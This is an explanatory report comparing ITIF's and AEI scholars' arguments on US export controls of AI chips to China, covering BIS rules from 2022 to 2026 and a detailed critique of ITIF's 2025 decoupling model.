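# ITIF and AEI on AI Chip Export Controls Against China: Arguments, Evidence and Predictions

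## AI chips, export controls and the two institutes

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and of the machines and software that Chinese factories would need to make them. These restrictions are export controls, government rules that forbid the sale of an item abroad or require a licence for it. People who agree that the United States should stay ahead of China in AI disagree about how broad the controls should be. Analysts at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argue that broad controls cost American chipmakers the revenue that pays for their research. China specialists at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), another Washington think tank, want to deny China more chips and more of the tools for making them.

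### What goes into an AI chip

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does thousands of calculations at once. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and running it means multiplying and adding those numbers in enormous batches, which an AI chip does much faster than an ordinary processor. Nvidia's H100 and Huawei's Ascend series are both AI chips. Khawam (2026) explains in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that these chips are used for training, in which developers create a model by processing vast amounts of data, and for inference, which is running the finished model for its users. Compute is the total processing capacity available for both.

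The arithmetic happens on the logic die, a piece of silicon about the size of a postage stamp with billions of transistors. Nvidia designs its dies but relies on foundries, companies that make chips to other companies' designs, to manufacture them. Its main foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. China's leading foundry is SMIC. The industry grades manufacturing processes in nanometres, with smaller numbers indicating finer, denser circuits. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, an ITIF commentary from spring 2025, put SMIC at 7 nanometres and reportedly close to 5, compared with 2 for TSMC. Foundries print circuits with light. The machines that print the finest features use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the United States and its allies keep them out of China. But Chinese factories own many older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which can print finer features than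 they were designed for if the operator exposes the same layer several times.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) so that its processor doesn't sit idle waiting for data. HBM consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the logic die. Packaging then joins the dies and memory into one unit. Huawei's Ascend 910C, for example, has two dies in one package, according to *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Packaging can make up for some weakness in the dies, and the Congressional Research Service warned in *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) that companies may get around the controls by grouping several chips made with older processes. But a manufacturer with too little HBM can finish few chips, however many dies it has, because packaging cannot replace missing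 memory.

No single country handles every stage of chip production. According to Khawam, American companies control chip design, partners such as TSMC control manufacturing, and American, Japanese and Dutch companies control the production of chipmaking tools. This arrangement gives Washington its leverage over China, but it also means Washington needs allies.

### From threshold to licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Many of them use a technical threshold to determine which products need a licence. *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, gives the threshold for HBM as a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack that covers 100 square millimetres therefore exceeds the threshold if it moves more than 200 gigabytes per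 second. For processors, BIS uses total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on.

A company that wants to sell a product above the threshold applies to BIS for a licence, and the outcome depends largely on the review policy. Officials applying a presumption of denial refuse the application unless there is a strong reason to approve it, while those reviewing case by case don't start out leaning towards refusal. The difference is one of degree, since BIS clarified in 2023 that it can still approve individual applications under a presumption of denial.

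Other controls target specific customers. Exporters need a licence to send controlled items to the foreign organisations on the Entity List, which include Huawei and SMIC. Because the list covers only the organisations it names, it can miss companies closely related to them. Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS never listed Honor, and the company resumed its partnerships with American firms. ChangXin Memory Technologies, which leads China's attempt to make HBM, was also still not on the list in September 2025 and could buy American tools.

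US export controls would not normally apply to a chip that a Taiwanese company makes in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule extends them to goods made abroad with American technology or software, which advanced chip factories generally depend on. In 2020 BIS applied the rule to chips made for Huawei. TSMC had manufactured Huawei's Ascend 910 in 2019. ITIF writes that after the restrictions, Huawei moved production to mainland China and by 2022 was making a slightly better version, the 910B.

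That account omits that Huawei later reportedly used shell companies to trick TSMC into making some 2 million dies for its Ascend processors, according to CSIS. Chris Miller, one of the AEI scholars, told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that Huawei relied on smuggled chips from Taiwan for most or all of its AI processors and on Korean imports for most or all of its HBM (Miller (2025), in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). The sale of Ascend chips in China is therefore weak evidence that Chinese factories can make them.

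Thresholds also encourage companies to design chips that fall below them. The first American rule covered a chip only if it was both powerful and quick at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 could exchange 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia made the A800 for Chinese customers, which exchanged 400 and so needed no licence. The A800 could compute as fast as the A100 but was somewhat slower at exchanging data, which matters mainly when very many chips train a model together. Nvidia adapted the H100 in a similar way and sold it as the H800, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its AI model.

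### The controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024

BIS announced the first package on 7 October 2022, in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). One half dealt with buying: advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and anything destined for a Chinese supercomputer now needed a licence. The other half dealt with making. Suppliers needed a licence to equip any factory in China that produced

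- logic chips with modern, non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below,
- working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or below, or
- flash memory with 128 layers or more.

BIS reviewed licence applications for Chinese-owned factories with a presumption of denial, and those for multinationals' plants case by case. Americans also needed a licence to support the development or production of chips at certain Chinese factories, so the package covered engineers' help as well as goods.

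BIS gave a military purpose for the controls, writing that China used such chips to build advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions and to commit human rights abuses. A few days later, it described a broader aim. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) reported that BIS told a public briefing on 13 October that the new approach was an effort to "maintain as large of a lead as possible", a phrase from a speech by Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser. CSIS also lists goals that go well beyond the armed forces: impairing Chinese AI by cutting off high-end chips, stopping China from designing and making its own, and stopping it from building its own chipmaking tools. A government worried only about military use could try to screen buyers, but to keep a national lead it has to restrict the whole country.

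The package of 17 October 2023, which BIS set out in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), mostly fixed gaps in the earlier controls. BIS dropped the speed of the links between chips as a criterion, which ended the licence-free sale of the A800 and H800. To prevent further workarounds, it added a threshold for performance density, roughly the processing performance per unit of die area. It also asked exporters to notify it before they sold certain chips just below the limits. To stop Chinese companies from buying through subsidiaries, BIS required a licence for controlled chips exported anywhere in the world if the buyer's ultimate parent had its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The package also covered more types of chipmaking tool and added 13 more Chinese organisations to the Entity List.

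Nvidia responded within weeks with the H20, a modified H100 with fewer processing cores. ITIF called it comparable to the H100, more energy-efficient and with slightly more memory. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the H20 is six times less powerful than the H200, a later Nvidia chip of the same generation. Nvidia had cut the computing power that training depends on and kept the fast memory that helps with inference, so ITIF's comparison is fair for memory but misleading for training.

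On 2 December 2024, BIS targeted the parts and tools China might use to build its own AI chips. *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) announced controls on HBM, 24 types of manufacturing equipment and 3 types of software, and added 140 entries to the Entity List, including factories, toolmakers and investment companies. Two new foreign direct product rules covered tools made outside the United States and could apply to a foreign machine that contained even one American-made integrated circuit. The HBM control also covered memory made abroad, which matters because South Korean companies are the main producers.

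BIS intended this package to slow China's development of AI that could change the future of warfare and to impair its development of "an indigenous semiconductor ecosystem", meaning a chip industry that no longer needs foreign suppliers. BIS thus explicitly aimed to hinder indigenisation, the replacement of foreign chips and tools with Chinese ones. ITIF's central complaint is that the controls speed it up.

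In all three packages, BIS justified controls on civilian buyers on military grounds. The justification depends on military-civil fusion, the Chinese government's policy of using commercial technology for its armed forces, because chips sold to a private company may end up serving the army.

### The turns since January 2025

The US government steadily tightened the rules until the end of 2024, then alternated between tightening and loosening them, sometimes within a few months. The 2025 dates below come from the Congressional Research Service and Khawam.

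- 15 January 2025: BIS issues the AI diffusion rule, which sorts countries into three tiers and caps AI chip exports to most of them.
- March 2025: BIS adds 42 Chinese organisations to the Entity List.
- April 2025: The Trump administration announces a ban on sales of the H20 to China.
- 13 May 2025: BIS announces the end of the diffusion rule and warns that using Huawei's Ascend chips violates US controls.
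- July 2025: BIS lifts a recent licence requirement for chip-design software after China agrees to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms.
- August 2025: BIS approves sales of the H20 and of AMD's MI308, with 15 percent of the proceeds to go to the US government.
- September 2025: BIS adds 23 Chinese organisations to the Entity List and withdraws standing authorisations from the Chinese plants of Samsung and SK Hynix.
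- December 2025: The administration says it will permit sales of the far more powerful H200.
- 13 January 2026: BIS moves the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, under a volume cap and a 25 percent tariff, as Tang and Tran describe.
- 21 January 2026: The House Foreign Affairs Committee votes 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block such sales.
- 31 May 2026: BIS confirms that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences for advanced chips, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).
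- 14 July 2026: Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, tells Congress of "minimal exports" of H200s so far, as reported in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).
- 19 November 2026: A rule on remote access to chips in foreign data centres takes effect and formally removes most of the diffusion rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
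- 19 November 2026: A House committee releases records of licences for more than 879,000 AI chips for China, marked approved but not shipped, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

Khawam sees the reversals as a break with the long-standing American position that national security controls are not negotiable. Tang and Tran note that the government has left open whether it wants to cap China's capability, slow its growth or only shape the conditions under which it grows. Whether the controls have worked depends on which of these goals one judges them by.

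### The two institutes

ITIF is a non-profit think tank for technology policy. It is friendly to industry and holds that high-tech companies need large markets because the revenue from one generation of products pays for the next. Four of its authors matter most for the dispute over chips. Robert Atkinson founded the institute and writes on technology and economic competition with China. Daniel Castro works on data and AI policy, and Stephen Ezell works on innovation and trade, including semiconductors. Trelysa Long is a policy analyst.

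Despite this outlook, ITIF is worried about China. Its 2025 commentary describes a state-backed drive to replace foreign chips with Chinese ones, which ITIF wants to slow. It praises the Biden administration for getting Japan and the Netherlands to withhold the most advanced chipmaking equipment, especially EUV machines, arguing that it is "much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". It objects to controls on the chips themselves when those controls cover the whole Chinese market.

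AEI is older than ITIF and has a broader scope. It was founded in 1938 to promote public understanding of "free, competitive enterprise", according to its profile in HeinOnline's *American Enterprise Institute* collection, and it also works on the world economy and US foreign policy. Individual AEI scholars support tighter trade restrictions, which is unexpected given that founding purpose. Derek Scissors is an economist who studies China's economy and its investment abroad. Miller, a nonresident senior fellow at AEI, is a professor at Tufts University's Fletcher School and wrote *Chip War*, a history of the semiconductor industry. Ryan Fedasiuk is a fellow who works on China and technology and previously advised the State Department on relations with China.

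AEI takes no position on chip controls. Miller's testimony carries a notice on the front that the institute "does not take institutional positions on any issues" and that the views are the author's own. AEI spokesperson Keller (2023) wrote that its scholars are free to disagree with management and with each other. An AEI piece on export controls therefore represents only the views of the scholars who sign it, and another AEI scholar could publish the opposite.

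Both camps regard China as a rival in a contest that matters for American power, and they draw on some of the same evidence. ITIF cites Miller's estimate that Chinese governments have probably put as much into semiconductors in nearly every year since 2014 as the United States did through the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. Both also worry about losing markets in third countries to China. Miller accepts that if China caught up, it could win those markets by selling chips below market price, though in late 2025 he saw little sign that it was close to catching up. ITIF fears that American restrictions would hand the same markets to Chinese companies.

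Neither side wants China's military to have advanced AI chips. ITIF calls the U.S. government "right" to keep them out of Chinese military systems, and the AEI scholars favour denying them to China as a whole, including its military. Tang and Tran consider it very difficult to verify who uses a chip inside China, because a buyer can pass it on after import, shell companies can hide the real user, and military-civil fusion blurs the line between commercial and military work. ITIF's preferred policy depends on distinguishing the two, since it would allow sales to the civilian market but not to the military.

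By Miller's reasoning, large sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies would erode America's lead in total computing power, even if perfect checks on users kept every chip from the Chinese army. He considers that lead a national interest in itself, and he expects AI to change the balance of power through its use across the whole economy.

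## ITIF's argument and its economic model: lost sales, less research

ITIF set out its case for selling chips to civilian customers in China most fully in 2023. In November 2025 it published an economic model estimating how much revenue, research and employment the United States would lose without the Chinese market. The model covers only part of the argument and has little bearing on ITIF's most disputed claim, that export controls help China build its own chip industry faster.

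### Why chipmakers need large sales

A chip company must spend heavily before it can sell anything. ITIF's *Export Controls Shrink the Global Markets U.S. Semiconductors Need to Survive* (2023) cites estimates by the consultancy McKinsey that a 5-nanometre chip costs about $540 million to design and a 10-nanometre chip $175 million. A factory module costs $5.4 billion to build for 5-nanometre chips and $1.7 billion for 10-nanometre ones. These are fixed costs, which stay the same however many chips the company sells. The marginal cost, the cost of making one more chip, is far lower, so the average cost of a chip falls as sales grow.

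Suppose, for illustration, that a company spends $500 million on designing a chip, pays $1,000 to make each one and sells it for $3,000. Each sale leaves $2,000 towards the cost of the design, so the company breaks even at 250,000 chips. If it sells 400,000, including 100,000 to China, it makes a profit of $300 million. Without the Chinese sales, it sells a quarter fewer chips and its profit falls by two-thirds, to $100 million.

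The money left after production costs also has to pay for designing the next chip. In the example, the company has $800 million left with the Chinese sales and $600 million without them. If the next chip costs $700 million to design, the company can pay for it out of sales only by selling to China. Otherwise it has to borrow, find investors or design something less ambitious.

The result depends on the numbers chosen. The company could afford the next design even without the sales to China if the design cost $550 million, and it would lose nothing if other customers bought the 100,000 chips. ITIF's argument is therefore strongest for a chipmaker with little money to spare and no other buyers.

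ITIF used a hypothetical company to show how much research spending adds to the sales a chipmaker needs to break even. The company has fixed costs of $400,000, makes each unit for $10,000 and sells it for roughly $14,500. It breaks even at just under 90 units, or at 250 if it must also put 20 percent of its revenue into new research.

That percentage is realistic. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chipmakers, told the US Trade Representative that the industry reinvests about 20 percent of its revenue in research, according to Opportimes' *Top 5 Facts About the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (2026). SIA also wrote that just over 70 percent of the industry's 2025 revenue came from foreign customers. American chipmakers therefore depend on foreign sales to pay for research, but these figures do not show how much they depend on China.

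### How lost sales could help China

ITIF's October 2023 essay *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness* put China at around one-third of all chip sales. By comparison, the United States gave up less than 1 percent of the world market when it banned chip exports to Russia. ITIF warned that losing the Chinese market could start a "death spiral", in which lower revenue leads to less research, then weaker chips, then still lower revenue. Companies would also lose the feedback from Chinese customers that helps them improve their products.

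In ITIF's statement on the October 2023 rules, Atkinson called China the most profitable part of the market for US firms, while the essay had called it one of the most profitable parts. Neither text gives profit figures. The one-third share also covers chips of every kind, including the ordinary phone and car chips that the 2022 and 2023 controls largely did not restrict.

If American companies stop selling to China, ITIF expects competitors to take their place. Chinese chipmakers would benefit from scale, as American ones do. Their average costs would fall as their sales grew, so they could charge less or earn more. State subsidies would also go further, because a company with larger sales makes smaller losses.

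ITIF also argues that controls push China to replace foreign chips sooner. The October 2023 essay points to the 7-nanometre chip that Huawei had just announced for its new phone, and cites an estimate that Qualcomm, an American designer of phone chips, would lose $11.8 billion in sales in 2024 as a result. Some observers had dismissed Huawei's chip because of its yield, the proportion of chips produced that work. ITIF replied that a low yield only raises the price, which the Chinese government is happy to subsidise, and that yields improve with experience. But a low yield also means fewer finished chips, and subsidies cannot fully make up for that if factories cannot buy more machines.

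ITIF's own research on China's chip industry makes the claim harder to accept as it stands. ITIF (2024) judged that progress would be very difficult for China in such a complex industry, "especially in the face of semiconductor export controls". The two positions can both be true, because a ban on American chips gives Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic ones, while a ban on tools makes domestic ones harder to produce. Controls speed up China's progress overall only if the extra demand outweighs the shortage of tools, and the 2023 essay measures neither.

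ITIF counts Chinese retaliation as a further cost of the controls. By October 2023 China had banned imports of memory chips from Micron, an American company, and exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. ITIF also rejects the argument that controls cost nothing because China will become self-sufficient anyway. In that case, it argues, the United States would give up years of revenue for no clear gain in security and lose the option of cutting off chips in response to Chinese aggression.

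ITIF sees only a modest military benefit from the controls to weigh against these losses. It cites the RAND Corporation's finding that most weapons systems do not use the kinds of chips the government controls, though it mentions exceptions such as computers that model nuclear detonations. Someone who shares Miller's view that a lead in total computing power is itself a national interest would see a much larger benefit.

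### Which controls ITIF accepts

ITIF was making this case before the first controls on AI chips. In 2019 BIS was drafting rules for "emerging and foundational technologies", a much wider field than chips. ITIF's *How Stringent Export Controls on Emerging Technologies Would Harm the U.S. Economy* (2019) estimated that if such rules cut US exports of the emerging technologies by 5, 10 or 20 percent, American firms would lose between $14.1 billion and $56.3 billion in sales over five years, which would threaten 18,000 to 74,000 jobs. The highest sales figure is four times the lowest because ITIF chose cuts ranging from 5 to 20 percent, and it did not predict which cut the rules would produce.

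In ITIF's press release (2019), lead author Ezell urged the government to use "extreme caution" in choosing technologies to control. The estimate soon reappeared in the debate over putting Huawei on the Entity List. IndustryWeek's *Huawei or the Highway* cited it alongside a more direct measure of the sales at stake. Huawei spent $70 billion on components in 2018, of which about $11 billion went to US firms.

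In its 2019 report, ITIF accepted restrictions on specific military technologies, drawn as narrowly as possible, but thought none would work without international coordination. In October 2023 it supported controls on chipmaking equipment that China could not copy soon, and wanted the government to relax them once China came close to doing so. It gave test equipment as an example of a badly chosen control, because Japanese companies could sell it to China while American companies could not.

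In May 2025, ITIF supported the EUV restrictions and a ban on military sales but opposed the diffusion rule and the ban on the H20. Nvidia had reported a $5.5 billion financial hit from the H20 ban.

Toolmakers need scale, as chipmakers do, and ITIF admits that restrictions on tools impose real costs on American and allied toolmakers. It wants to offset the damage by expanding technology markets in friendly countries. It can accept those costs because China cannot yet copy EUV machines or buy them elsewhere, so no competitor takes the lost sales. By the same logic, ITIF should accept a ban on advanced AI chips if China could neither make nor buy good substitutes. Much of its disagreement with the AEI scholars is therefore about how soon Chinese companies can supply such chips in quantity.

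ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) supports those sales partly because the H200 was no longer Nvidia's most advanced chip. Nvidia had moved on to a faster design, Blackwell, and planned another for 2026. By this reasoning, the government could let Nvidia sell older chips to China without giving up the American lead.

Castro, who had become ITIF's president by June 2026, was still criticising the government's approach in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro, 2026). The article carries a note that ITIF's supporters include corporations. ITIF openly sides with the chipmakers on this issue, and argued in its October 2023 essay that what is good for Intel is often good for the United States.

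### What the 2025 model calculates

*Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) estimates what the United States would lose if its chipmakers lost some or all of their sales to China, which Long calls decoupling. She took most of her data from SIA's *2025 Factbook* (2025). Companies worldwide sold $630.5 billion of chips in 2024, and US companies made 50.4 percent of those sales, about $318 billion. Customers in China bought $151.3 billion of chips, 24 percent of the world total. US companies supplied 50.7 percent of those, or $76.7 billion, which was about 24 percent of their worldwide sales.

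Long modelled four cases. In the mildest, the United States adds Chinese companies to the Entity List and American chipmakers lose 10 percent of their sales to China. In the others, they lose 25, 50 or 100 percent. Long chose these percentages rather than deriving them from particular rules.

To estimate who would replace the American companies, she removed them from the world market for each type of chip and assumed that the remaining countries would keep their relative sizes. US companies have 65 percent of the market for logic chips, for example, which leaves 35 percent for everyone else. A country with 5 percent of the market would therefore take one-seventh of the lost American sales. Mainland China gains about that fraction, $3.8 billion of the $26.3 billion that US companies lose in logic chips.

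Across all types of chip, full decoupling shifts the $76.7 billion as follows:

| Companies from | Sales gained |
|---|---|
| South Korea | $20.6 billion |
| European Union | $15.3 billion |
| Taiwan | $14.1 billion |
| Japan | $12.3 billion |
| Mainland China | $9.1 billion |
| Other countries | $5.3 billion |

Long then assumes that US companies spend a fixed 17.7 percent of revenue on research. Multiplying $76.7 billion by 17.7 percent gives a loss of about $13.6 billion, which she rounds to $14 billion. Research spending would fall 24 percent, from $56.2 billion to about $43 billion. She supports this result with a 2020 Boston Consulting Group estimate that decoupling would cut research spending by $12 billion, or 30 percent.

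She calculated job losses similarly. She divided the industry's revenue by its 345,000 American jobs to get about $921,000 per job, so a loss of $76.7 billion removes about 83,000 jobs. SIA estimates that each of these supports 5.7 others in the US economy, which adds roughly 475,000. Long could not determine how strongly employment responds to revenue, so she assumed that the two move in proportion. That may overstate the loss, because worldwide revenue includes sales of chips that foundries such as TSMC make abroad, and losing those sales removes no American factory jobs.

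Long also projected the losses five and ten years ahead. The amounts below are for single years and do not accumulate.

| | 10% of China sales lost | 25% lost | 50% lost | 100% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales lost, first year | $7.7bn | $19.2bn | $38.4bn | $76.7bn |
| Sales lost, year five | $8.4bn | $20.9bn | $41.8bn | $83.6bn |
| Sales lost, year ten | $9.1bn | $22.8bn | $45.5bn | $91.1bn |
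| Research lost, first year | $1.4bn | $3.4bn | $6.8bn | $13.6bn |
| Research lost, year five | $1.5bn | $3.8bn | $7.6bn | $15.3bn |
| Research lost, year ten | $1.7bn | $4.2bn | $8.3bn | $16.6bn |
| US share of world market, year five | 46.9% | 45.4% | 42.9% | 37.8% |
| US share of world market, year ten | 47.1% | 45.8% | 43.7% | 39.5% |

Without decoupling, US companies would have 48 percent of the world market in both years. Full decoupling lowers their share by about 10 percentage points after five years but only about 8 after ten. Research falls 21 percent short of the baseline in year five and 17 or 18 percent short in year ten. In a death spiral, these gaps would widen. They narrow here because Long's calculation leaves out a danger she describes in the text, that less research leads to worse chips and lower sales.

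### How far the model supports the argument

Long states that full decoupling is hypothetical and that the United States has imposed only limited controls. But in explaining her scenarios, she writes that the government will gradually extend controls to all semiconductor products. A month after she published, the Trump administration instead announced that it would permit sales of the H200. She also notes that China could itself shut out American companies. US controls would be the cause of those lost sales only if China acted in response to them.

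The $76.7 billion covers everything from memory to simple sensors, and the model has no separate figure for AI chips. A ban on all logic chips, the category that includes processors, would cost $26.3 billion in sales and, at 17.7 percent of sales, about $4.7 billion in research. By the same method, a ban on AI chips alone would cost less. But the method starts from actual sales in 2024, when controls had already stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips in China. It therefore leaves out what those chips would have earned, and its estimates could overstate or understate the cost of the AI chip controls.

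Mainland Chinese companies gain $9.1 billion of the $76.7 billion, or 12 percent. About 81 percent goes to companies in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan. In the model, then, decoupling hurts American companies and mostly benefits companies from friendly economies, which does little to support the claim that controls strengthen China's chip industry. The real Chinese gain could plausibly be larger, because Long distributed the sales by existing market share and the Chinese government favours domestic suppliers. But in that case the model omits the effect of that preference, which matters most to ITIF's case.

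The allies' gains also depend on Long's stated assumption that the United States does not use the foreign direct product rule, which BIS had already used against Huawei. If the rule stopped allied companies from replacing American ones, Chinese customers would have to buy more from Chinese suppliers or go without. The model cannot show how much of each would happen, and ITIF and the AEI scholars disagree about that.

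Another simplification in Long's model inflates South Korea's gain. The model assumes that US companies hold 50.7 percent of China's market for every type of chip, though Long notes that the share obviously varies. In her own data, the American share of the world memory market is 25 percent. If US companies had that share in China too, they would lose about $10 billion of memory sales instead of $20.1 billion, and South Korean companies would gain about $8 billion of those sales instead of $16.1 billion. Using the American share of the world market for each type of chip barely changes the total American loss or the Chinese gain.

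The model fixes research spending at 17.7 percent of revenue, so a 24 percent fall in sales must cut research by 24 percent. It therefore assumes the link between sales and research that ITIF wants to demonstrate. Long calls the fixed share conservative, arguing that companies generally spend a smaller share of revenue on research when revenue falls. SIA's *Factbook* shows the opposite for 2001 and 2002, when sales fell steeply but companies largely protected their research, which rose as a share of revenue. That slump was temporary, however, and companies might cut research more deeply if they expected never to regain the Chinese market.

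Long also assumes that no other customer buys the chips that China would have bought. This is reasonable for a product designed for one Chinese company, but much less so when chips are scarce and a manufacturer can sell the same product elsewhere. SIA counts a chip as sold to China when an equipment maker there buys it, even if the finished phone or computer is then exported. After a full ban, some of that assembly could move to other countries and continue to use American chips.

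Two discrepancies in the data suggest that Long's dollar figures are too low. The *Factbook* values China's market at $185.1 billion on one page and at 24 percent of world sales, or about $151 billion, on another. Long took the 50.7 percent American share from the page with the larger figure but applied it to the smaller one. With the larger figure, US sales to China would be about $94 billion and the research loss $16.6 billion. SIA also puts total US research spending in 2024 at $70.0 billion. Long's total is only $56.2 billion because it assumes research was 17.7 percent of sales, a share taken from an international comparison that uses a different method. On SIA's total, research was 22 percent of sales, and losing $76.7 billion of sales would cut it by about $16.9 billion.

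Long's five-year results imply that US companies' share of China's market would fall from 50.7 percent in 2024 to about 31 percent even without decoupling. Her table has no column for that case, but the figure can be worked out from the mildest form of decoupling, in which US companies lose a tenth of their sales and have 28.3 percent of the market five years later. That is nine-tenths of about 31 percent.

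The appendix explains the fall. Long projected the size of the Chinese market and American sales in it by separate methods:

- For the Chinese market, she extended the long-run growth of world sales and gave China its average share of them over the previous ten years. Her results imply a share of about 32 percent, compared with 24 percent in 2024. China's market therefore jumps from $151 billion to about $266 billion in five years.
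- For American sales in China, she extended their growth rate from 2020 to 2024, which works out at only 1.7 percent a year. They rise from $76.7 billion to $83.6 billion.

US sales of $83.6 billion in a $266 billion Chinese market amount to a 31 percent share in year five. By year ten, the same calculation gives 26 percent, again without any decoupling. Long nevertheless describes this baseline in her main text as having a "stable U.S. market share". If US companies had kept 50.7 percent of the market, they would have had $135 billion of Chinese sales to lose in year five, about 60 percent more than she reports. The low growth rate also comes from a period in which, according to SIA, export controls helped to reduce shipments to China, so the baseline that is supposed to show normal growth already includes some of the effect of earlier controls.

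A similar reset affects the Chinese companies. Their share of the world market was 4.5 percent in 2024, and in the model it is 7.5 percent five years after full decoupling. But Long's ten-year averages alone raise it to 6.3 percent, so decoupling adds only 1.2 percentage points.

The market has since outgrown these projections. LaRocca (2026) reports in *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* that US companies sold $425 billion of chips in 2025. That is already more than the $396 billion Long expected in year five without decoupling. SIA expects world sales to exceed $1.5 trillion in 2026, according to Evertiq's *Global semiconductor sales hit $403 billion in Q2* (2026), while Long's figures imply about $1.1 trillion in year ten. The 2025 figures cast further doubt on the fixed research share, since US companies' sales grew by about 34 percent that year and their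 research spending by about 10 percent.

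## The case AEI's China scholars make for denying technology

AEI's China scholars begin with compute, which they think limits what AI developers can do, whereas ITIF begins with chipmakers' revenue. The United States and its allies have far more compute than China because they make nearly all the world's advanced chips, and Chinese factories will not be able to make enough for some years. So every advanced chip that an American company sells to China narrows the lead, as does every tool that helps a Chinese factory make more. The scholars also hold that Beijing wants to stop depending on foreign chips whatever Washington allows companies to sell, so sales would not keep Chinese customers loyal for long.

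Miller focuses on the US lead in compute, Fedasiuk on how to protect it, and Scissors on Beijing's intentions. They differ on how soon China could catch up and on which controls work best.

### Why compute would limit Chinese AI

According to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*, many experts in 2022 expected AI to keep improving as long as developers used more data, larger models and more computing time. The essay quotes Miller's view that "the real cause" of the first controls was the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI.

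Compute also limits how many people can use a finished model. In April 2026 Fedasiuk gave a briefing with Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. FDD Action's *Strengthening Export Controls* (2026), the published summary, reports an estimate that one running copy of Anthropic's Mythos model needs 25 to 50 Nvidia B200 chips. At about $35,000 per chip, each copy needs chips costing $0.9 million to $1.75 million, and a developer needs many copies to serve many users at once. A country short of chips could therefore have an excellent model but be unable to offer it widely.

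But the briefing also contained evidence that compute matters less for ordinary work. Mythos has an estimated 5 to 10 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model. Fedasiuk and Singleton thought models with 14 to 80 billion parameters, which can run on a company's own computers, were good enough for perhaps 70 to 80 percent of a desk worker's job. Chinese developers give such models away. Chinese models' share of worldwide AI use, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that models process, rose from about 1 percent in 2025 to about 30 percent in 2026. Chinese companies gained this share despite a shortage of advanced chips, which seems to hold them back mainly in building and running the largest models.

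### Miller on computing power, talent and electricity

Miller told the Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that leadership in AI depends on computing power, "brain power" and electrical power. He said the United States had a large lead in computing power and a shrinking one in talent, while China had a large lead in electricity.

American data centres used about 4 percent of the country's electricity in 2024, and the Department of Energy estimates that the share could reach 12 percent by 2028. In Virginia, a large data centre may wait up to seven years for a grid connection. China builds power plants much faster and, by some estimates, could have 400 gigawatts of spare generating capacity by 2030. China would therefore have the electricity to run advanced chips, and selling it those chips would supply the input it lacks most.

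Miller cited a 2023 estimate that 47 percent of the world's leading AI researchers came from China but only 28 percent worked there, while the United States produced 18 percent and employed 42 percent. Since then, more Chinese researchers have stayed at home, including the young teams behind DeepSeek, who could not study abroad during the pandemic. Miller thinks the easiest way for the government to support American AI is to strengthen its lead in talent. Of the three inputs, export controls protect only the lead in compute.

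Miller doubts that AI will suddenly leap to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and expects it to transform many industries over many years. According to the Brookings essay, looser controls may be right if superintelligence is not imminent. Miller thinks gradual change can still shift power, because he expects AI to raise productivity, make the world more dependent on data centres, and produce global technology companies that help governments gather intelligence and exert political pressure.

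His view that AI will spread through the economy over decades makes denial harder to sustain. The United States would have to stay ahead that whole time, giving China decades to build its own chip industry, whereas a lead of two or three years at the right moment might be enough if a single breakthrough settled the contest.

Miller testified that he expected the United States and its partners to keep a "dramatic lead" in compute for several years. He cited estimates by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that put China's capacity to make the most advanced chips below 5 percent of the West's in 2026 and 2027. He concluded that China, with about 20 percent of the world economy, would have access to only 5 percent of the world's AI compute. But the estimates cover only production, and Miller pointed out that Chinese companies also use chips they import, smuggle or rent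 in foreign data centres. The lead he describes therefore depends on closing those routes as well as on China's limited capacity to make chips.

Other evidence supports Miller's view of the factories. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans. The best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, and under those plans they would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Huawei's next chip would be less powerful than its best existing one. In April 2026 Miller still saw "a significant lead in chip manufacturing" for the United States and Taiwan, according to Hemispheres' *Silicon Hegemony* (2026).

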